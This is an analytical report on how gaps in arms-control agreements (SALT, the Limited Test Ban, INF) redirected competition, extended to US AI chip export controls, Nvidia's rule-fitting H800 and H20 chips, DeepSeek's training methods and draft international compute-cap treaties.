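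Many officials doubted this at the time. The Department of Defense history reports that in 1972 the Joint Chiefs thought such an attack with the SS-9 would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the air force considered the danger grossly exaggerated. The National Security Council staff pointed out that the United States could still retaliate from submarines. The air force had an interest in defending the reputation of its missiles, and these judgements came before the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs, so they do not settle whether the danger was real in the 1980s.

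*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, a 2008 paper by Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, draws on Soviet documents. It concludes that American intelligence had greatly overestimated the accuracy of the new Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos, and that the Soviet Union could not have destroyed most American missiles in a first strike. In the earlier example of an attack on 1,000 silos, lowering each warhead's chance of success from 80 to 40 per cent would raise the number of surviving missiles from 40 to 360.

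Intelligence forecasts of warhead numbers were also too high. Kieninger cites projections of as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, more than twice what Norris and colleagues count. If Podvig is right, the failure to ban MIRVs damaged American security less than Garthoff and others feared. It still did harm, because the United States acted on the threat it perceived and in 1986 deployed the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads.

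The agreement also left out bombers and mobile intercontinental missiles, but the two countries made little use of these gaps. The United States had 457 bombers at the end of 1972 and 376 in 1978, with about the same number of weapons. The Soviet Union had 157 bombers in every year from 1970 to 1982. Neither country deployed mobile intercontinental missiles while the agreement was in force, though the American warning may have discouraged the Soviet Union. The growth was in MIRVs, which both countries wanted anyway. If launcher limits simply moved a fixed amount of competition into other weapons, some of it should have gone into bombers.

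### Limits on missiles with MIRVs

The next round of talks began in Geneva in November 1972. The unequal launcher numbers had become a political problem in the United States, as Marshall Wright, a White House official, had predicted the day before the signing. In a memorandum quoted by Kieninger, he said the fact that the Soviet Union had an active missile programme and the United States did not would persuade only the most sophisticated 5 per cent of Americans. The rest would ask why the United States had not had one. American negotiators now insisted on equal totals.

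According to the Department of Defense history, Kissinger's committee considered three possible equal limits on each side's combined total of missiles and bombers: 2,200, the American level; 2,500, the Soviet level; and about 1,500, which would have meant large cuts. Kissinger thought the Soviet level would be the easiest to negotiate but doubted that Congress would pay to build up to it.

James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, wanted equality in throw-weight, the payload that a country's missiles can lift. He thought the number of launchers or MIRVs was the wrong measure because a large missile can carry more warheads or bigger ones. In August 1974 he told Kissinger that a lead in MIRVs meant little when American missiles were small and inaccurate. He thought the Poseidon missile could never destroy a Soviet silo.

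In November 1974 President Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, met Brezhnev at Vladivostok and agreed that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. This was the first agreed limit that took MIRVs into account, but it was generous. Norris and colleagues count 2,106 American launchers and bombers at the end of that year and 2,423 Soviet ones, so only the Soviet Union was over the total, by 23. The United States was on course to have 1,046 missiles with MIRVs (550 Minuteman IIIs and 496 Poseidons), and the Soviet Union was only starting to deploy them. The agreement also didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so 1,320 missiles with ten warheads each could carry 13,200.

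Cruise missiles, which Laird had requested just after the first agreement, then became an obstacle to the second. The two sides also disagreed about the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the Americans thought might be able to reach the United States. The Ford Library Museum's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, an American working paper, contains one way round the dispute, which was to leave the Backfire and cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range unlimited for the time being. Mobile missiles would now count towards the totals.

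### Limits on warheads

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna in June 1979. It kept the totals of 2,400 and 1,320, but the first was due to fall to 2,250. The 1,320 now also included bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. Within that total, each side could have up to 1,200 missiles with MIRVs, of which no more than 820 could be on land.

SALT II also limited the number of warheads on each missile. No existing type of land-based missile could carry more warheads than its owner had already tested on it, which meant ten for the SS-18. A new type could carry up to ten, and a submarine missile up to fourteen. Negotiators could set this limit without inspections because each side could watch the other's flight tests. American officials thought the SS-18 was powerful enough to carry twenty warheads or more. If they were right, the Soviet Union could have added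 more than 3,000 warheads to its existing SS-18s had there been no limit.

The Senate never voted on the treaty, because Carter asked it to wait after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both countries still mostly kept to the limits for several years. In June 1985 the White House announced that it would dismantle a missile submarine to stay under the ceiling on missiles with MIRVs. Norris and Cochran note that the navy took the USS Sam Rayburn out of service that September. This is good evidence that the limit was binding, since the submarine could have stayed in service. The United States abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986.

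The Soviet Union had 818 land-based missiles with MIRVs, two short of the SALT II limit of 820. The treaty may have stopped it there, or Soviet negotiators may have obtained a limit that matched existing plans. The number of warheads on Soviet land-based missiles levelled off at 6,420 in 1984, five years after the treaty was signed. By then the Soviet Union had finished replacing its older missiles.

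The growth in American warheads in the 1980s was largely in bomber weapons, which rose from 3,384 in 1982 to 5,070 in 1987, according to Norris and colleagues. Air-launched cruise missiles were an important part of this increase. SALT II limited the number of cruise missiles on each bomber, but its ceilings left plenty of room for them. The United States had begun developing these missiles before it signed the treaty, so their growth also looks like the continuation of existing plans.

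The two countries did not agree to limit total warheads until they signed START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in July 1991. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, with no more than 4,900 of the warheads on ballistic missiles. The treaty specified how many warheads to count for each type of missile, and inspectors could visit a base and look at the front end of a missile to check that it carried no more than that number. The Soviet Union had refused this kind of access in 1970, when inspections might have made it easier to agree on a MIRV ban.

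The counting rules still allowed actual forces to be well above 6,000 warheads. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it could hold. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten even if it could carry twenty. The negotiators accepted this because it encouraged each side to keep more of its warheads on bombers, which take hours to reach their targets and are of little use for a surprise attack.

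Even so, the reductions were large. The Naval Submarine League puts the American force at about 12,304 warheads in 1990, more than twice the new limit. Norris and Cochran estimate that the Soviet and then Russian force fell from 11,252 warheads in 1990 to about 7,250 in 1996. The breakup of the Soviet Union and Russia's inability to afford to maintain the old force also contributed, but START I required cuts that SALT I had not. It halved the number of heavy Soviet missiles, from 308 to 154, and limited what each could carry.

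## The nuclear test ban and the INF Treaty

In START I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to undercount the weapons on bombers, so some gaps in treaties are intended. Two other nuclear treaties help show why governments leave such gaps. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned many American and Soviet land-based missiles but did not limit missiles on ships and aircraft.

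### Why underground tests stayed legal

The test ban covers explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that the treaty also bans an underground explosion if radioactive debris crosses the border of the country responsible. The three governments signed it on 5 August 1963, after eight years of intermittent talks.

The American and Soviet governments had hoped to ban all tests but could not agree on inspections. A nuclear explosion in the air leaves debris that other countries can sample, while an underground one may produce only a tremor that resembles an earthquake. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that in 1958 experts from both sides thought 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But the two governments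 disagreed about who would staff the posts and how often inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Americans first wanted 20 visits a year and later thought 8 to 10 would do, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept 2 or 3 at most. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

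The two sides were so close on the number of inspections that this cannot have been the only obstacle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want a comprehensive ban. According to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they had already concluded that such a ban needed both adequate inspection and permission to continue tests too small for others to detect. In 1959, 1961 and 1962, the United States had also suggested a ban that exempted underground tests, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963.

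The Chiefs then supported the treaty on conditions listed in the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. The first was a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests. Senators heard similar assurances about new weapons when they considered SALT I nine years later.

### Testing before and after the treaty

The table below gives the average number of tests per year. The figures come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, which Fedchenko and Ferm Hellgren compiled for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

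| Years | US, atmosphere | US, underground | Soviet, atmosphere | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–58 | 20.8 | 2.8 | 10.3 | 0 |
| 1959–60 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–62 | 19.5 | 33.5 | 68 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964–70 | 0 | 44.9 | 0 | 15.7 |
| 1971–80 | 0 | 20.7 | 0 | 23.5 |
| 1981–90 | 0 | 14.9 | 0 | 14.9 |

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its parties, which was a large gain for public health. Burr and Montford cite a study by American health agencies, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. A fully contained underground test releases almost no fallout, but the National Security Archive (2013) describes American and Soviet tests after 1963 that vented radioactive gas and particles across borders.

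Weapons development continued underground after the treaty. The two superpowers carried out another 1,177 underground explosions between 1964 and 1992. Some Soviet explosions were for civil purposes such as excavation, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025), the overwhelming majority of all countries' tests served to develop weapons or study their effects. Even large warheads could be tested underground. In November 1971 the United States exploded a device of just under five megatons beneath an Alaskan island to test the warhead of its Spartan anti-missile interceptor, as the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* records.

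The test ban treaty redirected Soviet testing underground. The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests before the treaty, and it carried out 110 in the seven years after 1963. The United States shifted earlier, with 57 underground tests in 1962, more than in any year after the treaty. Kennedy had resumed underground testing in September 1961, two weeks after Khrushchev broke the moratorium, but waited until the next spring to resume testing in the atmosphere. He may have been preparing for a treaty, but public anger about fallout was reason enough to start underground.

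Underground tests could replace atmospheric ones well for designing smaller warheads, though they cost more. They were less suitable for studying the effects of very large explosions or checking that a complete weapon worked in realistic conditions. The Joint Chiefs expected the treaty to prevent the United States from overtaking the Soviet Union in high-yield weapons, but they had never considered the largest ones important.

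### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed it in December 1987. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet.

The INF Treaty grew out of a dispute over the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. One was a land-based version of the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was developing for its ships. The two versions had similar nuclear warheads and ranges. The treaty required the United States to destroy the land-based version but let it keep the naval one, which was a very close substitute.

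The INF Treaty left out ships and aircraft for practical reasons. NATO relied on American aircraft to defend Europe, and those aircraft could carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. Nuclear and conventional Tomahawks looked alike from the outside, so limiting the nuclear ones at sea would have required inspectors on warships, and the US Navy did not want Soviet officers aboard.

The Soviet Union wanted limits on these weapons. *Negotiating Primacy*, a 2025 article on the parallel talks about long-range forces that led to START I, shows that Soviet negotiators proposed in 1982 to ban all cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. When talks resumed in 1985, the United States opposed any limits on sea-launched cruise missiles.

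### Did the United States plan the gaps?

In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that this was part of a strategy. The Soviet Union had larger armies and, from the 1970s, larger missiles, while the United States was better at electronics, precision manufacturing and computing. He thinks American negotiators used treaties to limit the fields where the Soviet Union was strong and leave open those where the United States was stronger. He cites their repeated efforts to exclude tactical aircraft from the talks, let each side replace land-based missiles with sea-based ones, and count bomber weapons leniently. He calls the INF Treaty the most successful case, because it moved competition to the sea and air, where the United States had advantages in geography, organization and allies.

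Some officials thought this way. Maurer's other article, *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes how Laird and his deputy, David Packard, approached the ABM Treaty. In 1969 they expected Congress to pay for only two American sites, so they favoured a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same number. When they later thought Congress might pay for four, they asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. But Nixon and Kissinger decided the Soviet Union would accept only equal numbers, and the treaty gave each side two sites. Laird and Packard also made sure that research into new kinds of defence stayed legal.

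The evidence on the INF Treaty is thinner. Maurer quotes one official, Reagan's Secretary of State George Shultz, on the weapons it left unlimited. Shultz said that the treaty did not limit American aircraft and that these made "a critical contribution to NATO's defense". He evidently valued the aircraft, but the quote does not show that he wanted to draw the Soviet Union into competing with them. The United States had also spent years developing and deploying the land-based missiles it then gave up.

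There is also little sign that the INF Treaty moved American effort into air- and sea-launched missiles, which it did not limit. The US Air Force had cruise missiles on its bombers by 1982 and the navy had Tomahawks on its ships by 1984, years before the treaty was signed in 1987, so their later growth looks like a continuation of existing programs. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the nuclear Tomahawks off the navy's ships, which is hard to explain if the treaty was meant to shift nuclear competition to the sea. Conventional Tomahawks remained important, and the navy had used them heavily in the Gulf War earlier that year.

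The Soviet Union broke up four years after signing the treaty, so it had little time to compete in missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Russia later did, and more cheaply than one would expect from the argument about geography. A navy can use such a gap without controlling the oceans: in October 2015 Russia fired 26 cruise missiles at targets in Syria from four small warships on the Caspian Sea, about 1,500 kilometres away. By then the United States had also accused Russia of testing a banned land-based missile, which Russia denied.

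Maurer does not claim that the 1963 test ban was a success of the same kind. He says that the Eisenhower administration wanted to stop testing while the United States was ahead, and that the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty only after it had caught up in atmospheric testing. The figures support him. When the moratorium began in late 1958, the United States had carried out 174 atmospheric tests and the Soviet Union 83. By the end of 1962, the totals were 213 and 219.

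American officials disagreed about which country would benefit from the underground gap. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told the Senate that the treaty could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, according to Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*. The Joint Chiefs thought that the Soviet Union could use underground tests to catch up in small warheads, though at great expense. McNamara needed votes for the treaty, and the Chiefs wanted a large testing programme, so neither was a neutral judge. At the end of 1962 the United States had carried out 89 underground tests to the Soviet Union's two, which supports McNamara on the starting position. But the Soviet Union was testing more often than the United States by 1976, so the advantage in numbers was temporary. (Numbers of tests say little about how good the resulting weapons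 were.)

A simpler explanation is that the two sides could not have reached agreement without the gaps. This is largely right for the test ban, which became possible only when both sides stopped trying to settle the inspection of underground tests. Cameron argues that the superpowers used treaties mainly to prevent war and to keep countries such as West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. He adds that agreement also required support from allies and the Senate. Continued American modernization reassured those who feared that a treaty would weaken the United States. McNamara privately told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that their two countries should "continue to expand their forces" under the test ban.

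The gap in the INF Treaty was also a concession made to reach agreement, this time by the Soviet Union. The United States refused to limit its ships and aircraft, and Gorbachev accepted a treaty without those limits. The two explanations are therefore compatible in this case. Maurer is probably right that American negotiators protected their country's strengths, but he has not shown that competition moved as a result.

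### Countries outside the treaties

France and China did not sign the test ban. Fedchenko and Ferm Hellgren list 46 French atmospheric tests between 1966 and 1974 and 23 Chinese ones between 1964 and 1980. That is 69 in seventeen years, compared with 175 by the two superpowers in 1961 and 1962 alone. Their tests still put some fallout in the air, but they were far too few to replace the testing the treaty had stopped.

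Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would press China to give up its nuclear programme, or at least isolate the country. The treaty did not stop the programme, and China tested a bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing. It did not cause the programme either, because China's leaders had decided in the mid-1950s to build a bomb.

The INF Treaty gave China a clearer advantage. It bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia and some other Soviet successor states, so China could build as many land-based missiles of the banned ranges as it liked. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. China had good reasons to want such missiles, since Taiwan, American bases in Japan and Guam, and the seas around them are all within 5,500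 kilometres of its coast. Its build-up therefore looks like something it would have pursued without the treaty. But the treaty stopped the United States from answering with similar missiles on land, which gave China a relative advantage even if the treaty did not lead it to build any extra missiles.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let a party exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened its security. The INF Treaty had no such clause, so a party that wanted to respond with banned missiles could only withdraw, on six months' notice. The United States withdrew in August 2019. It gave Russian cheating as its legal reason, but American officials had also complained about China. Maurer had argued the year before that the treaty still helped the United States against Russia and should perhaps be expanded. His argument applies less well to China, which was not a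 party and could build both the missiles the treaty banned and those it did not limit.

### Failure and purpose

Burr and Montford call the test ban a public health success and also a sign of a deeper failure to stop all testing. Both judgements are fair, because the treaty had several aims. Its preamble names general disarmament as the principal aim (NTI, *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, 1963). The parties also say that they seek to end all nuclear tests "for all time" and want to stop the contamination of the environment (text reprinted by Salem Press). Underground testing defeated the aim of ending all tests, but it helped reduce contamination, because governments would probably have kept testing in the air if their only alternative had been to stop altogether.

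The INF Treaty did not limit missiles on ships and aircraft, and how one judges that gap also depends on what one wanted from the treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that supporters of disarmament praised the treaty for eliminating a whole, though narrow, category of weapons. They could regard the missiles it left out as work for a later treaty, but for an official who wanted an American advantage, leaving them out was a reason to sign.

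Almost any treaty can be called a success if its purpose is chosen afterward, so evidence of the purpose should come from before the results were known. Governments also change their minds about whether to close the gaps in a treaty. In 1963 the test ban's signatories promised to keep negotiating for an end to underground tests. When other countries called a conference in January 1991 to extend the ban to those tests, the United States told them it would block any amendment.

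## Export controls on AI chips and the chips and methods that followed

Governments have apparently never tried an international cap on AI compute. The nearest case is the controls that the United States has placed on exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. They differ from a treaty because the United States imposes them without any commitment from China. China can design its own chips, and the controls do not limit how many chips American companies use at home.

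Export controls hold back only one of the two rivals, so they probably give China more reason to look for substitutes than an equal cap would. Controls are also easier to change than a treaty. The naval powers took eight years to limit the number of cruisers, while the US government rewrote its chip limits after one year.

### What the rules measured

The first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. It required a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse, to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. The first condition concerned arithmetic speed. The trillions of operations the chip could perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it worked on, had to come to at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations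 a second on 16-bit numbers just reaches that threshold. The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results. The new licence requirement did not cover chips with slower links, however fast their arithmetic. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, therefore sold the A800 and H800 in China, which were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the H800's links run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900, "for regulatory compliance".

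The table below uses the specifications usually published for the server versions of these chips. Processing performance is the 2022 rule's measure of arithmetic.

| | A100 | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | 312 | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Processing performance | 4,992 | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 900 | 400 | 900 |
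| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced this test and extended the controls to more countries. The Bureau explained that some chips below the 2022 thresholds had still been useful for training. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, the new rule covered any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more, whatever the speed of its links. It also covered less powerful chips with a high enough performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this condition, a manufacturer could have sold more, smaller chips instead.

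The H800's processing performance was more than three times the new limit, so Nvidia offered China the H20 instead. The H20's processing performance was 2,368, just under one of the new thresholds, 2,400. Its performance density was about 2.9, just under the 3.2 at which a chip with its processing performance would have been controlled. The Bureau had stopped limiting the speed of links between chips, so the H20 could have the full 900 gigabytes a second. The rules had never limited how fast a chip could read its own memory, and the H20 did this faster than the H100.

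Fast memory is especially useful for inference. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) and stored data about the earlier text. Zhao and colleagues explain that reading memory then becomes the main bottleneck, rather than arithmetic. The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for training, but it can write text about as fast as the H100 when memory is the bottleneck.

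Both times, Nvidia weakened the property that the rule measured and maintained or improved the others. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) treats this behaviour as the familiar result of turning a measure into a target. Navies did much the same when they built cruisers to exactly 10,000 tons. But the H20 was much weaker for training than the H800, so the second rule still imposed a meaningful limit.

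### Licensing since 2025

The Trump administration closed the gap for the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a licence to export it. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory or link speed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) puts the resulting charge for unsold stock at several billion dollars.

The administration reversed this decision in July 2025, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. Gupta and Reddie note that the sales were for approved customers and that the government would take a share of the revenue. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House, said that officials seemed to have approved some H200 sales but that he did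 not think any chips had been shipped. He also called it an oversight that the controls had not covered the H20 earlier.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader framework that sorted countries into three tiers, set quotas on computing power for many of them and controlled the export of the most advanced closed models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it. McGuire says the framework is technically still on the books but agrees that nobody enforces it.

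The controls also do not prohibit renting chips. McGuire said that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on computers rented from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The 2026 paper *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the controls themselves provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, or to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips.

### How DeepSeek worked with slower links

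In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model trained on 2,048 H800s. Many writers took it as proof that the controls had backfired. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim, that the controls acted as a "selection pressure" and forced Chinese developers to become efficient. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise argues that hardware constraints pushed them towards efficient methods.

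DeepSeek's papers partly support this. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips had to send each other a lot of data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

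Zhao and colleagues describe three methods that they chose with the H800's links in mind:

- They avoided tensor parallelism during training. This common technique splits a single calculation among several chips, which then have to combine their results, and it works badly over slow links.
- They wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets a chip compute on one batch of data while it sends or receives another.
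- They limited each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers, which reduced traffic between servers.

Avoiding tensor parallelism is the clearest response to the export rule. DualPipe is less certain, because the technical report says it also saves time when chips have little data to exchange. The limit of four servers is even weaker evidence. Nvidia had slowed the links between chips inside a server, but the limit reduces traffic on the links between servers, which are slower still, so it would probably have been just as useful with unrestricted H100s.

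Other methods in V3 save memory or arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones. It also compressed the data the model stores about earlier text to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. These savings help a developer with few chips, though they have little to do with slow links. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand. They do not name the constraints, though the American controls are the obvious candidate.

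### What the training cost includes

DeepSeek's report gives V3's training cost as $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report says this covers the final training run but not earlier research and test runs. The figure also excludes the price of buying 2,048 chips and the engineers' pay. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* attributes a cost of under $6 million to R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, but the published figure is for V3.

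McGuire mentions private speculation that the real cost was closer to $500 million. This is weak evidence, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. A company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, staff and failed experiments before a final run that costs $6 million.

The number of operations is a better measure of efficiency than the price. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B needed 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times as many, mostly because it uses all its parameters for every token, while V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of them. The export controls did not push every Chinese developer to V3's design. Alibaba, which was under the same controls, trained its Qwen2.5 72B model with all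 parameters active for every token, at 394 billion operations per token.

### Is there a Chinese lead in efficiency?

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that Chinese AI companies do not have an advantage in efficiency. It finds no strong evidence of one in DeepSeek's models or in Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and attributes most claims of one to mistakes in counting chips. It also argues that researchers in the United States and China already work as hard as they can on efficiency, and that advances in one country soon reach the other.

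The argument about incentives is persuasive. A method that saves 10 per cent of training compute is worth more to a company with a billion-dollar bill than to one with a ten-million-dollar bill, so American developers have good reason to look for such methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 innovations used in V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. He thinks even this overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

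Chip scarcity may still have redirected Chinese research, even though China has no lead in efficiency. DeepSeek published its methods, so American developers could adopt them. If scarcity led DeepSeek to a discovery, it would have raised efficiency in both countries, and a comparison between them would show no difference. Barnett allows that strict limits on compute could plausibly shift research towards methods that need less of it.

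*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* also cites a RAND report that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much to operate as comparable American ones. The paper calls this a direct result of the controls, but operating costs also depend on model size and the prices of electricity and hardware, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much effort the controls added.

### Redirection and continuation

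The chips are a clear case of redirection. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 to fit export rules that had already been issued, and it had no other good reason to slow the H800's links to other chips or the H20's arithmetic. However, Nvidia was an American seller protecting its market, whereas in the naval cases the countries that had accepted the limits redesigned their own ships.

DeepSeek's methods look mostly like a continuation of earlier work, with some changes because of the controls. They build on mixture-of-experts research from 2017 and 2021, before the first rule, and Nvidia's software already supported training with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, so there is no record of how it behaved without controls. It probably avoided tensor parallelism, and did some of its scheduling work, in response to the H800. The larger savings from mixture-of-experts and 8-bit numbers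 would have appealed to any company that wanted to train a model cheaply.

The controls seem to have limited how much compute Chinese companies can get. McGuire points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies say they are short of it. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, projects that the United States will add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. If China could legally buy advanced chips in large numbers, the ratio would fall to about two to one. These forecasts suggest that Chinese companies would buy many more chips if they could.

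It is less clear that the controls freed effort for better algorithms. A Chinese company that cannot buy H100s may spend the money on researchers, but the money can also go to weaker chips, computers rented abroad, smugglers or Chinese chipmakers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The controls may have redirected effort into research, but this has not replaced the missing chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei at 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects a fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

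China's total AI capability is therefore probably lower than it would have been without the controls, though nobody can say by how much. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire, puts Chinese models three to six months behind American ones, while the Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If Mallaby is right, Chinese developers have made up for much of the missing compute. Better algorithms may have helped, but developers have also copied American advances, used smuggled chips and rented computers abroad. The size of the gap does not show how much each contributed.

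## Draft treaties on compute and the work they leave uncounted

Unlike the American chip controls, a treaty would limit both rivals. Two drafts, both from outside government, show how this might work. The main provision of the earlier one, from 2023, is a global compute cap. The draft also covers emergency plans, whistleblower protection and communication channels between governments, but leaves the agency that would enforce the cap to later negotiations. It would come into force 60 days after a second country ratified it, even if neither country were an AI power.

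The other draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) assumes that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text, in fifteen articles with a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks), possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

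### What the 2025 draft counts

| Subject | Rule | Gap it is meant to close |
|---|---|---|
| New models | No training above 10^24 FLOP | – (the main limit) |
| Medium-sized training runs | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | New methods that make smaller models more capable |
| Existing models | No further training above 10^23 FLOP | Improvements to models that are already over the limit |
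| Chip clusters | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in declared, monitored facilities | Training that nobody monitors |
| Chip production | Tracking from the factory, with a possible limit on annual output | Untracked chips and stockpiles |
| Research | Bans or monitoring for work that advances general AI or weakens verification | Progress that needs no extra compute |
| Revision | Emergency changes to thresholds take effect at once | Limits that fall out of date |

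The limit of 10^24 FLOP would clearly constrain developers. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models above it, and DeepSeek's V3 had used at least three times that much compute. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below current levels. That treaty required the naval powers to scrap ships, though, while this agreement would let people keep using existing models.

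For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit the training code in advance and give supervised access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China would each have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. A run below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

The draft also covers number formats. Chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a treaty that converted everything to 16-bit operations might count an 8-bit operation as half an operation. The draft counts it in full, because it uses the higher of the converted figure and the plain number of operations.

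Developers usually continue training a model after the main run, for example to improve its reasoning, which is called post-training. The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. The parameters of many of these older models are public, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but the drafters think governments can prevent large modifications. The limit applies to each run, and a final text would have to settle whether several runs on the same model count together.

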